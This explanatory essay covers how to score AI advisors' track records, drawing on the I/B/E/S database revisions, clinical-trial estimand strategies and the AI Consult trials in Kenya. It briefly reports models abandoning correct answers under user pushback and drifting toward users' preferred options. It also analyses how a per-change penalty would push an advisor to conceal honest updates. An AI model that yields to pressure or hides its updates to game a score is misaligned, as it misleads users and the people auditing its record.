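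Changes to the advice after the user acts shouldn't affect the score for that decision. If the assistant had warned eleven months later that the repaired machine was about to fail, the warning might have deserved its own entry, but it would have come too late to help the user choose between repair and replacement.

The record-keeper often won't know when the user acted. Reasonable substitutes are the last reply in the conversation or the version standing 24 hours after the question, as long as the record-keeper chooses between them beforehand. Using the date the user acted has a drawback even when that date is known, because the advice may influence when people act. If users wait until the advisor's estimate reaches 80%, the record will contain no lower estimates, and nobody will learn whether the advisor was right to make them wait.

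### The I/B/E/S database

All of these rules require the old versions to be kept unchanged. For years, this did not happen in I/B/E/S, a database of stock analysts' recommendations collected by the data vendor Thomson Financial. Each record gives the broker, the stock, the date, usually the analyst's name, and a rating from 1 ("strong buy") to 5 ("strong sell"). Researchers and investors use the database to work out whose advice has been worth following.

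*Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of the database downloaded between 2000 and 2007. It checked each copy against the next over the period both covered, where the two should have been identical. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of records had changed. The highest figure comes from the 2004 and 2005 copies, which differed in 97,582 places. The table totals the changes across all six comparisons and gives Thomson's main explanation for each kind.

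| Kind of change | Effect on the record | Number | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | The rating changed, for example from "buy" to "hold" | 15,828 | Brokers asked for their old ratings to fit a new scale |
| Deletion | The record vanished | 131,413 | Clerks overwrote a translation table, and Thomson removed records it had included by mistake |
| Addition | A record with an old date appeared | 74,214 | Lost records came back, and others entered by mistake |
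| Anonymization | The analyst's name vanished | 23,828 | Thomson revised its file of which analyst covered which stock |

Errors in Thomson's translation table removed many past ratings from the history. Brokers word their ratings differently, so Thomson used the table to convert each broker's phrases to the five-point scale. If a broker switched from "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might overwrite the old phrase instead of adding the new one. At the next export, the software could no longer translate the old phrase, and all of that broker's "market perform" ratings dropped out of the history. One broker lost 1,716 recommendations this way in September 2001. They came back in November 2002, apparently without notice to subscribers, but Thomson did not fix the underlying process until the researchers enquired in 2007.

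Thomson said these errors were inadvertent. Ljungqvist and colleagues present no evidence of fraud, and they note that a data vendor has little obvious reason to falsify its own history. But accidental errors can still affect some kinds of recommendations more than others. In every copy, bold recommendations, those well above or below the average rating for the stock, were more likely than others to need correction. In the 2002 copy, they made up 30.4% of all records and 37.3% of those that needed correcting.

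Most of the alterations were deliberate. After a 2003 settlement between US regulators and large banks over conflicts of interest, many brokers moved from four or five ratings to three. Some also asked Thomson to convert their past ratings so that old and new advice would be on the same scale. This was reasonable, but the database then no longer showed what investors had been told at the time. Thomson estimated that about a fifth of the alterations between 2002 and 2004 were its own mistakes in carrying out such requests. A few brokers also had their records removed, and Thomson did notify its clients of those removals.

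To measure the damage, the researchers took the 2007 copy, in which Thomson had corrected its errors, and reversed the changes brokers had requested. Compared with this version, between 10% and 30% of the records in the earlier copies were wrong, missing or out of place.

The errors made the advice look less valuable. In the corrected data, share prices rose by an average of 3.02% over the three days around an upgrade and fell by 4.72% around a downgrade. In the 2004 copy, the rise was only 2.30% and the fall only 3.79%. The main reason is that the 2004 copy included eight research groups' computer-generated ratings, which Thomson's clients were never supposed to see. Once the researchers took out the records that Thomson later deleted, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

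Other tests erred in the opposite direction. A common strategy is to buy shares whose average rating has improved the most and bet against those whose rating has worsened the most. For the years before 2001, the 2003, 2004 and 2005 copies make this strategy look 7% to 8% more profitable than the corrected data do.

The study also tested whether good analysts stay good. Every six months, the researchers ranked analysts by how share prices had moved around their upgrades and downgrades, then compared the top and bottom fifths over the next six months. In the corrected data, the top fifth did better by about 2.5 percentage points per recommendation. The gap is 3.08 points instead of 2.56 in the 2002 copy, about 20% too large, and 2.65 instead of 2.46 in the 2004 copy. It is too large in five of the six earlier copies, and by a statistically significant amount in three of them. Some skill persists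 in every copy, so the errors alone don't explain it. But someone who used the 2004 copy would have underestimated what the average upgrade was worth and overestimated how reliably past success predicts future success.

A record of AI advice could go wrong in the same ways. Its keeper also needs a table that converts phrases such as "I'd go with the repair" into categories, and one careless edit to that table could remove every recommendation that used the phrase. The safest design stores the advisor's exact words permanently and puts the categories in a separate column, with a new column added whenever they change. Tamper-evident logs can show whether anyone has edited the original text.

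### When the user objects

AI assistants sometimes change their advice because the user argues with them, which rarely happens to hurricane forecasters. Yang and colleagues tested models with a scripted user who kept pushing one answer. In one in five of the conversations where a model gave way, it had moved off that answer again by the end. On personal choices, the models usually ended up endorsing the user's option, so a record of last answers would consist mostly of options the users were already arguing for.

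An assistant is sometimes right to change its answer after a user objects. If the user says an engineer found that the motor had burnt out, the assistant has an excellent reason to stop recommending a repair. If the user says a friend's repair lasted only a month, that is a poor reason, because it concerns only one other machine. If the user doesn't want a second-hand machine, the assistant would give worse advice by ignoring that preference. The record therefore needs to include what the user said before each change, so that graders can distinguish new facts and preferences from mere repetition.

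Suppose users object in 100 conversations where the choice is between two options and one turns out to be right. The advisor's first answer is right in 70. After the objections, it switches from right to wrong in 20 and from wrong to right in 10.

| Answer that counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First | 70% |
| Last | 60% |
| Any answer given | 80% |

Counting any correct answer is indefensible here, for the same reason as giving full credit to a list of every option. Scoring the first answer is easier to defend, because the advisor gives it before the user steers it. But a user who leaves the conversation with the wrong recommendation gets no benefit from having seen the right one earlier. The main score should therefore use the answer that stood when the user acted, with the first answer's score beside it. If everyone in the example acted after the last reply, the main score would be 60%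 and the first-answer score would be 70%, showing that the advisor's giving way to objections had lowered its score by 10 percentage points.

An advisor can change its recommendation without withdrawing its earlier forecasts. The dishwasher assistant switched to recommending a replacement but never withdrew its estimate that a repair had a 70% chance of lasting a year. That forecast still stood when the user paid the engineer, so it should be scored.

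### Advisors that avoid changing their advice

An advisor trying to protect its reputation may instead change its advice too little. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models managers who want others to think they learn quickly. Early on, they overreact to new information, because bold moves suggest that they know something. Later they respond too little, because changing course would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong.

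*Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) tested how people react to changes in advice. The experiment, at Waseda University in Tokyo, had 262 participants. A hidden pot held either three blue balls and two red ones or the reverse. In each round, an advisor saw three balls drawn from the pot, each put back before the next was drawn, and told a guesser "blue" or "red". The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, so the advisor's evidence built up. In most versions, there was some chance that the advisor earned money whenever the guesser picked a particular colour.

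A guesser with no other information should always follow the advice, since even a hint from an advisor who might be biased is better than nothing. Yet guessers followed possibly biased human advisors only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow advice that had just changed, and the longer advice had stayed the same, the less likely they were to follow it. When guessers knew the advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but changes still did. Both effects were weaker with computer advisors, and neither was statistically significant when guessers knew the computer was unbiased.

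Users have good reason to be less confident in advice that has just changed. An advisor who weighs all the evidence switches colour only when more of the balls drawn so far favour the other colour. With three draws a round, the new colour can then be ahead by one, two or three balls. Each ball of lead multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the new advice has between a 60% and a 77% chance of being right. With a lead of six balls, the chance would be 92%, but the guesser hears the same single word in each case. If the advisor stated its probability, users would not have to guess its confidence from how often it changed its advice.

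The experiment shows that people penalise changes in advice, but it doesn't show that advisors avoid making them. Unbiased human advisors changed their hints 3.66 times on average in the first ten rounds, compared with 2.61 for unbiased computer advisors. The human advisors seem to have relied too much on the latest draw, since their advice matched the majority colour of the three balls they had just seen in 89.5% of cases. In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers avoid changes to protect a reputation built up over a career, which a short game with a stranger can't reproduce.

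A badly designed record could create the same reluctance in an AI advisor. Suppose an advisor's honest estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Leaving the published figure at 0.3 adds (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 to its expected Brier score, so the advisor scores better by publishing the change. But if the record-keeper adds a penalty of 0.05 for every change, the advisor scores better by concealing any change smaller than about 22 percentage points, because 0.22² is roughly 0.05. If the record-keeper scores only the first version, publishing a change does nothing to improve the advisor's score.

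Some users have good reasons to want stable advice, though. According to Local 10, the National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials rely on its forecasts for costly decisions such as ordering evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smaller track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around while the official track moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

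The National Hurricane Center measures consistency separately from accuracy, by how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official track forecasts for the 2023 to 2025 Atlantic seasons were about as accurate as a leading average of several models, but more consistent. A record of AI advice could likewise show the average size of an advisor's changes to its forecasts next to its Brier score, without combining the two.

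The direction of each change is also worth recording. If an advisor's probabilities reflect all the evidence available to it, nobody should be able to predict from one change whether the next will be up or down. A long run of small changes in the same direction suggests that the advisor has already reached a new estimate but is reporting the change gradually. Frequent reversals suggest that it overreacts to the latest evidence or objection.

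## Advice that is followed in part or ignored

Users often take only part of the advice they get. In the pension experiment *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 400 employees in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. They then saw an AI-recommended portfolio and could revise their own. About 81% made a change, and those who did moved roughly halfway to the recommendation on average.

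The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive an AI's recommendation of either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the difference between the recommended ones (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). Adding a short explanation of the AI's reasoning had no detectable effect on this figure.

When the advice is a single number, uptake is easy to calculate:

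uptake = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (advised choice − first choice)

A saver who holds 20% in shares, hears that 60% would be better and settles on 40% has an uptake of 0.5. For several products, the researchers used a version that amounts to

uptake = sum of (change made × change advised) ÷ sum of (change advised)²

Suppose a saver has everything in fund A, and the AI recommends moving 40 percentage points to fund B. The saver moves 10 points to B and 20 to fund C, which the AI never suggested. The saver's changes to A, B and C are −30, +10 and +20, and the advised changes are −40, +40 and 0, so uptake is (1,200 + 400) ÷ 3,200 = 0.5. Another saver who moved 20 points to B and none to C would also score 0.5. The difference matters because the first saver's returns depend partly on fund C. In the experiment, close to half of the average revision, by a measure based on squared changes,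 went in directions unrelated to the recommendation.

People who followed the advice closely also differed from those who didn't. After the task, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Participants with this false belief moved about 14% of the way from their original portfolio to the recommended one, while everyone else moved 26%. Some may have adopted the false belief afterwards to justify their choice.

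### Three failure rates from the same cases

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because patients stop taking their pills, skip doses or switch drugs. An *intention-to-treat* analysis counts every patient in their assigned group, whatever treatment they took. A *per-protocol* analysis counts only the patients who followed the study's plan.

Suppose an assistant has advised on 100 cases.

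| What the user did | Cases | Bad outcomes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Followed it in part | 57 | 9 | 16% |
| Ignored it | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| All cases | 100 | 17 | 17% |

The assistant's failure rate is 17% under intention to treat. It is 10% under per protocol, but coverage falls to 20%, and with only 20 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. A record-keeper might also argue that an advisor has failed whenever the user rejects its advice. All 23 rejections would then count as failures, including the 17 that ended well, and the rate would be (2 + 9 + 23) ÷ 100 = 34%.

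The record-keeper has more choice in how to count the 57 cases where advice was followed in part. If they count as followed, the failure rate among followers is 11 out of 77, or 14%. If each counts as half a case, it is 6.5 out of 48.5, or 13%. The record-keeper needs to define "in part" and choose how to count these cases before seeing the outcomes.

### Why followers look better

Even useless advice could produce the table's pattern, in which 10% of repairs fail when users follow the advice and 26% fail when they don't. Suppose half of 100 repairs are easy and fail 10% of the time, while the other half are hard and fail 30% of the time, whatever the assistant recommends. Suppose also that users mostly follow the advice on easy repairs.

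| | Advice followed | Advice ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Easy repairs | 4 of 40 failed | 1 of 10 failed |
| Hard repairs | 3 of 10 failed | 12 of 40 failed |
| All repairs | 7 of 50 failed (14%) | 13 of 50 failed (26%) |

Followers have about half the failure rate of the others, although the advice changed nothing. The record-keeper can correct for this if they noted in advance which repairs were hard. Followers failed in 10% of easy repairs and 30% of hard ones, and each kind makes up half of all cases. The estimated failure rate if everyone had followed the advice is therefore 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, which is correct here. But the calculation can only correct for differences that the record-keeper wrote down.

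Such differences can be large. *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* (Fleming, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) discusses EXSCEL, a heart-disease trial that compared the diabetes drug exenatide with a placebo. In the 30 days after patients stopped their assigned treatment, they had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at roughly 5 to 10 times the rate of patients who were still taking it.

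The placebo group helps to explain why. Patients who stopped the placebo and later began exenatide or a similar drug had about 7 times the risk of those who stayed on it. Stopping a placebo doesn't cause heart attacks, so most of the gap presumably comes from differences between the patients who stopped and those who didn't. The equivalent ratio in the exenatide group was 10, so comparing the two groups would not simply cancel out the bias.

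Users may also ignore advice because they can see that it is bad. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 10 of 100 cases, and users spot 8 of these, do something sensible instead, and follow the advice in the other 92. Only 2 of those 92 cases involve harmful advice, so a record of followed advice shows about 2% harm. Counting all 100 outcomes also gives 2%, because users prevented the other harm. To find the true rate of 10%, someone has to judge the advice itself as well as what happened afterwards.

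### Five strategies from drug trials

Drug regulators now expect researchers to say precisely which question a trial answers. The main guideline is the *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (European Medicines Agency, 2020), from the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common standards for regulators. It introduces the term *intercurrent event* for something that happens after treatment begins and affects what the outcome means or whether there is one, such as stopping a drug, adding another drug or dying. For an AI advisor, the equivalent event is the user departing from the advice.

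The guideline lists five strategies for such events. Researchers choose before the trial starts, and they can use different strategies for different events.

| Strategy | Equivalent rule for advice | Failure rate in the 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Count the outcome, whatever the user did | 17% |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if every user had followed the advice | 10% if the full followers are typical |
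| Composite variable | Count rejecting the advice as a failure | 34% |
| While on treatment | Count results only until the user departs from the advice | Depends on when users departed |
| Principal stratum | Count only the kind of user who would follow the advice | 10% |

*Treatment policy* is the strategy behind intention to treat. It needs the fewest assumptions, as long as the record-keeper also finds out what happened to users who ignored the advice. If the record-keeper loses touch with those users, the missing outcomes probably differ from the known ones, for the reasons above.

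Many users want to know how well the advice works if they follow it, and the *hypothetical* strategy is meant to estimate this. But the outcome of following the advice in full is known for only 20 of the 100 cases. Without any assumption about the other 80, the failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%.

The record-keeper also has to specify the imagined situation, because "if the user had paid for the repair" could mean that the user had more money or that the engineer charged less. According to the guideline, there is little value in asking what would have happened if patients who stopped a drug because of side effects had somehow kept taking it. Similarly, if users ignore an assistant's plan because it requires tools they don't own, imagining that they had the tools hides a flaw in the advice.

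A *composite* outcome makes sense when the event is itself a bad result. If a patient dies, there is no later blood test to analyse, and the death should count as a failure. Likewise, if a user scraps a repaired dishwasher after three months because it keeps leaking, the advice to repair it has failed.

Counting every rejection as a failure is harder to justify because it rewards advisors for being agreeable. Suppose the assistant in the example instead recommended whatever each user already planned to do. Nobody would reject its advice, and if the outcomes stayed the same, its failure rate would fall from 34% to 17%. Fleming and colleagues similarly object to counting patients who stop taking a drug as failures, because a drug could then look better just by being easier to keep taking.

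Under the *while on treatment* strategy, if an investor followed an AI's plan for eight months and then sold, only those eight months would count. To show the danger, Fleming and colleagues imagine a treatment that harms frail patients, who then stop taking it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 75% of patients are vigorous and have a 10% failure rate with or without treatment. The other 25% are frail, and treatment raises their failure rate from 40% to 60%. Treatment therefore raises the overall rate from 17.5% to 22.5%. But if all the frail patients stop treatment immediately and drop out of the analysis, the treated group has a failure rate of 10%, compared with 17.5% for the untreated group, and the harmful treatment looks beneficial.

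The *principal stratum* strategy defines a group by what people would do. With one advisor, the users who would follow its advice are simply the 20 who did. Comparing two advisors fairly would require users who would follow whichever one they had, but nobody can identify them, because each user shows only how they respond to the advisor they have. If 60% of users follow advisor A and 40% follow advisor B, the share who would follow both could be anything from 0% to 40%.

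Many published trials don't make the choice clear. The systematic review *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* found that 95% of trials had at least one intercurrent event, but its reviewers could work out how researchers had handled them in only 49%. Only four trials stated a strategy. Where the reviewers could tell, 77% of trials counted everyone's outcome regardless of such events. Of 24 trials in which patients died, 19 used an analysis that estimated what would have happened if nobody had died.

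### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

A large trial in Kenya shows how clinicians respond to AI advice and how hard it is to apply intention to treat in a busy clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which tested AI Consult, a tool in the electronic medical records of Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. As a clinician types, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a critical concern, but the clinician is free to disregard it.

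The trial ran in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers gave the tool to 52 officers chosen at random and withheld it from 51. They randomised officers instead of patients because what an officer learned from the tool with one patient could affect how they treated the next.

The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family doctors judged the reported problems without knowing each patient's group.

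Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted result favours the AI, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison partly measures differences between clinics. Results favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, though each clinic's result was very uncertain. The overall estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a plausible range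 from 13 fewer to one more.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what the officers did about them.

| Officer's response to the alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Followed fully | 19.5% |
| Followed in part | 57.3% |
| Not followed | 23.2% |

The panel rated 49.4% of the alerts as definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% as mostly so. It rated 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But it considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the alerts justified in only 28.4% of cases.

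Officers made 284 justified decisions but fully followed the alert in only 195 cases, so in at least 89 cases an officer was justified in following it only in part or not at all. Counting every departure from the advice as the user's mistake would misclassify those cases.

Partial uptake also makes any benefit harder to detect. Suppose that following a red alert fully halves a patient's risk of treatment failure and following it in part cuts the risk by a quarter. At the uptake the panel found, the average cut would be 0.195 × 50% + 0.573 × 25%, or about 24%. If only 40% of visits produced a red alert, the cut across all patients would be about 10%, lowering a failure rate of 2.0% to 1.8%. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit.

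### Patients missing from "intention to treat"

The trial's main analysis is labeled "intention to treat", which is accurate in one important respect, because patients stayed in the AI group whether or not their officer paid attention to the alerts. But the analysis included only 9,347 of the 10,591 patients who had consented and were eligible. The other 1,244, about 12%, dropped out for several reasons.

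| Reason | Patients |
|---|---|
| The officer had not consented to the study | 570 |
| Officers from both groups saw the patient | 306 |
| Several officers from the same group saw the patient | 254 |
| The patient withdrew or the researchers lost contact | 101 |
| No link to the electronic record | 13 |

The paper's results section reports that the main analysis left out the 254 patients who saw several officers from one group. This exclusion is the hardest to explain, because either all of a patient's officers had the tool or none did. It also conflicts with the methods section, which describes an intention-to-treat analysis that keeps patients whose care departed from the study plan.

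Leaving these patients out of the analysis probably made little difference. At the trial's average failure rate, they would have added about five treatment failures to the 196 in the analysis. But patients sometimes saw a second officer because they came back for a follow-up review, so they may have been sicker than average. If 10% of them had a treatment failure, they would have added 25 failures instead of five.

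The paper also reports a per-protocol odds ratio, which is the same at 0.77. That is little reassurance, because the two analyses cover almost the same patients, with identical AI groups and control groups that differ by 33. "Per protocol" refers to the study's procedures, not to whether officers followed the advice, so the result doesn't show how patients fared when officers acted on the alerts.

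### Fewer errors in the notes

An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had a more encouraging main result. It compared officers with and without AI Consult in 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and OpenAI paid for it. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

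The study also shows how much an advisor's results can depend on efforts to get people to act on its advice. Penda tracked uptake with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final signal was still red. In the first month, the rate was 35% to 40% whether or not officers could see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, praised officers who used the tool well and told each officer how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

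Diagnostic errors fell by 6% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and by 16% afterwards. Penda also made the tool faster and refined its instructions during that first month, so the coaching may not be the only cause of the larger drop. The later trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, which may be one reason its results were weaker.

Penda could calculate the "left in red" rate for officers without the tool because the software ran silently during their visits. Between 45% and 50% of those visits began with a red signal, and about 40% ended with one, so some problems were resolved without anyone seeing an alert. A record-keeper who counts every action that matches the advice as uptake would credit the advisor with some decisions that users would have made anyway.

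In both studies, the tool improved the notes without clearly improving patients' health. Their main results, 16% fewer errors in the first and no clear effect on patients in the second, conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Korom and colleagues also phoned patients, and 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. In the later trial, reviewing doctors again preferred the notes written with the tool, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high.

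Most errors in the notes don't lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. The 2025 figures imply that about 35% of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error, while the later trial found treatment failure in about 2% of patients. The notes also look better if an officer copies a suggestion into the record, even if the patient never takes the medicine. Raters often disagreed about what counted as a diagnostic error, with a kappa of only 0.23.

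Patients' outcomes and ratings of the notes both belong in a track record, under separate headings. The ratings can reveal improvements too small to show in patients' health, but only the outcomes show whether the advice did any good.

Advice that was not seen needs its own category, separate from advice that was rejected. In one case from the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks. This death would be in the tool's record if every case counted, but not if only followed advice did. A record of the advice's quality should show that the alerts were right, and a record of the product should show that they may never have reached the officer.

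### Is it sound to count anything less than everyone?

Statisticians disagree about how far researchers should depart from intention to treat. Fleming and colleagues, several of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, want trials to follow every patient to the end and the main analysis to count every outcome, treating deaths and similarly serious events as bad results. They consider the hypothetical, while on treatment and principal stratum strategies unsuitable for the main analysis in most trials, but acceptable for exploring the data.

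Their main argument is that random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, and removing people because of something that happened later can make the groups different again. Statistical corrections for this depend on assumptions that nobody can test. They also argue that a doctor who prescribes a drug doesn't know whether the patient will keep taking it, so an average over patients who do and don't is more useful.

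*Commentary on Fleming et al* (2025) replies that trials can have two separate causal effects to estimate, the effect of assigning people to a treatment and the effect of adhering to it. On this view, a researcher who studies adherence is asking a different question, not misusing the data. Wright (2023), in *Response to Ting*, defends the hypothetical strategy with the example of diabetes trials. Patients whose blood sugar stays too high may receive a rescue drug. If this happens more often in the placebo group, an analysis that counts everyone is partly comparing the new drug with the rescue drug. The new drug could then look useless even if it works well.

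Fleming and colleagues prefer to solve that problem by changing the trial. Researchers could compare the new drug with standard care from the start, or run the trial where doctors don't normally use the rescue drug. That is good advice for trial designers, but someone keeping an AI assistant's track record can't decide what else its users have access to.

The two sides are closer when the event is unrelated to the treatment. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) describes FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways of giving fluids to patients having emergency bowel surgery. Researchers have to assign patients shortly before the operation, but surgeons sometimes cancel it because the patient has recovered or become too ill. Those patients never receive the fluids, so including them only pulls the measured difference towards zero. Kahan and colleagues conclude that it is more relevant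 to ask about the patients who have surgery. Fleming and colleagues also accept excluding the others, because the choice of fluid method could hardly affect whether surgery goes ahead and the analysis would exclude no more than about 2% of patients.

The same test works for advice. If a burst pipe destroys the kitchen before the engineer arrives, the record-keeper can reasonably leave the case out, because the pipe would have burst whatever the assistant had recommended. If the user cancels the engineer because the assistant's instructions were confusing, the record-keeper has to keep the case in.

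The users in a track record weren't assigned to an advisor at random, unlike the participants in the trials this dispute is about. Counting everyone in a trial keeps the comparison between two groups fair, but a record of one advisor has no second group. The 17% failure rate in the example therefore doesn't measure the effect of the advice, since users might have failed just as often without it. Counting everyone is still the best main rule, because it prevents the record-keeper from choosing cases after seeing the outcomes and prevents an advisor's failures from being reclassified as "not followed" to improve its score.

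The other figures are useful alongside it. The European Medicines Agency guideline suggests that researchers who count everyone also report how often each intercurrent event occurred. For the 100 cases, that means reporting the 17% together with how many people followed the advice fully (20), followed it partly (57) or ignored it (23). A hospital deciding whether to buy the assistant would mostly care about the 17%, since its staff will probably ignore some advice too. A user who intends to follow the advice exactly would rather have an estimate of the result if everyone followed it fully, adjusted for known differences such as case difficulty, with the assumptions stated.

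All of this depends on recording, before the outcome is known, how far the user followed the advice. A user whose repair has failed may remember following the assistant's instructions more closely than they did, or blame themselves for a step they skipped. Briefly asking users, a few days after the advice, what they did and why would avoid much of this bias. It would also distinguish users who rejected the advice because they knew something the assistant didn't from those who never read it.

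## Separating the AI's contribution from the user's

The result of a decision depends on the user as well as the advice, so an AI advisor can have several scores on the same cases. Its *stand-alone* success rate is how often the advice itself is right. The *joint* success rate is how often users who have the advice decide correctly. The *added value* is the joint rate minus the rate the same users would achieve without the advice.

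Suppose users face a series of choices between two options, one of which is right. Users alone are right 60% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and users with the AI's advice 75%. The developer can truthfully claim a success rate of 80%, a success rate of 75%, or an improvement of 15 percentage points.

The joint rate is below the AI's own because users sometimes overrule good advice. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, users on their own are right in 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are then right in 48 cases and both are wrong in 8. They disagree in the other 44, where the AI is right in 32 and the users are right in 12. If users side with the AI in three-quarters of the disagreements, with no sense of who is right, they choose correctly in 24 of the 32 and 3 of the 12. Adding the 48 cases where both are right brings the total to 75. Users would be right in 80 cases if they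 always followed the AI, and in 92 if they could always tell who was right.

Real users often fall short in the same way. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a paper on judging whether two photographs show the same face, reports that people with AI help were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of the earlier studies it discusses.

A company that wants to automate the decision needs to know the stand-alone rate, while one that wants to buy the assistant for its staff needs to know the added value and has to measure it on staff like its own. For example, experts who are right 78% of the time alone and 82% of the time with the same AI gain only 4 points from it.

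Added value can be negative even when the advice is informative. Suppose a £50 test would show for certain which of two parts has failed, and a user without advice would always pay for it. If an AI that is right 90% of the time persuades the user to skip the test, the success rate falls from 100% to 90%. The user may be content with that, having saved £50, but a score based only on whether decisions were correct would count the drop in accuracy and not the saving.

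Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse this effect for users who can buy as much or as little information as they like, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. A test with a fixed price doesn't meet this assumption. Where the assumption holds, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions if the world has only two possible states, but it can if there are three, because it may make users confident enough to stop investigating when more investigation would have improved their choice.

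### Splitting the credit

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, divides a joint result by giving each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. In the example, the AI and the user together score 25 points above chance.

| Who joins first | Points the AI adds | Points the user adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 80 − 50 = 30 | 75 − 80 = −5 |
| User | 75 − 60 = 15 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
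| Average | 22.5 | 2.5 |

The AI gets credit for 22.5 of the 25 points. This seems a fair way to share a bonus, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to use the AI, since a user who stops using it loses 15 points, not 22.5.

The split also depends on the starting point. If always choosing the same one of the two options would succeed 70% of the time, only 5 points are left to share, and the same calculation gives the AI 12.5 and the user −7.5. The calculation also requires all four success rates, but an ordinary log of advice and outcomes contains only the joint one.

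### Twelve ways to hold a doctor responsible

American health insurers have long had to decide who is responsible for a shared result. Some rate doctors as high, average or low cost, but one patient may see several doctors about the same illness. *Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?* (2010), a summary from the research organisation RAND, gives the invented example of a patient with heart disease. Over a year, she visits her primary care doctor four times ($400), has a treadmill test ($500), sees a cardiologist once ($175) and needs $400 of drugs and blood tests.

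One possible rule assigns the whole $1,475 to the doctor with the most visits, here the primary care doctor. Another assigns it to the doctor who generated the largest share of the costs. If the cardiologist billed for the treadmill test, the cardiologist has the largest share, at $675 against $400.

*The Effect of Different Attribution Rules on Individual Physician Cost Profiles* (Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues, 2010) tested how much the choice of rule matters by applying 12 such rules to the insurance claims of 1.1 million adults in Massachusetts. The rules differed in whether they assigned whole patients or single episodes of illness, whether they counted visits or costs, how many doctors could share responsibility, and what minimum share of the visits or costs made a doctor responsible.

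| Measure | Lowest of the rules | Highest of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes assigned to any doctor | 20% | 69% |
| Average share of a doctor's own billing that counted in that doctor's profile | 13% | 60% |
| Doctors whose cost category differed from the one under the usual rule | 17% | 61% |

The usual rule assigned each episode of care to the doctor with the largest share of its costs. Switching to the alternative that differed most from it changed the category of three in five doctors, although their treatment of patients stayed the same. RAND estimated that even with a fixed rule, common methods would put about 22% of doctors in the wrong one of two categories, because differences between doctors' scores partly reflect chance.

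Later studies tested such rules. *Patient Attribution* (2018) applied five common methods in a health system that already had a list of which doctor was responsible for which patient. The methods picked the right doctor for only 22% to 45% of patients. Carlin, Feldman and Jung (2025), in *Provider Attribution in Medicare*, compared 16 methods for the US public insurance programme for older people. They recommend one that assigns a patient to another clinician only if it finds no primary care doctor, because it assigned the most patients and usually chose the same clinician each year. Year-to-year consistency is a sensible test when nobody knows the right answer, although a method can repeat the same mistake every year.

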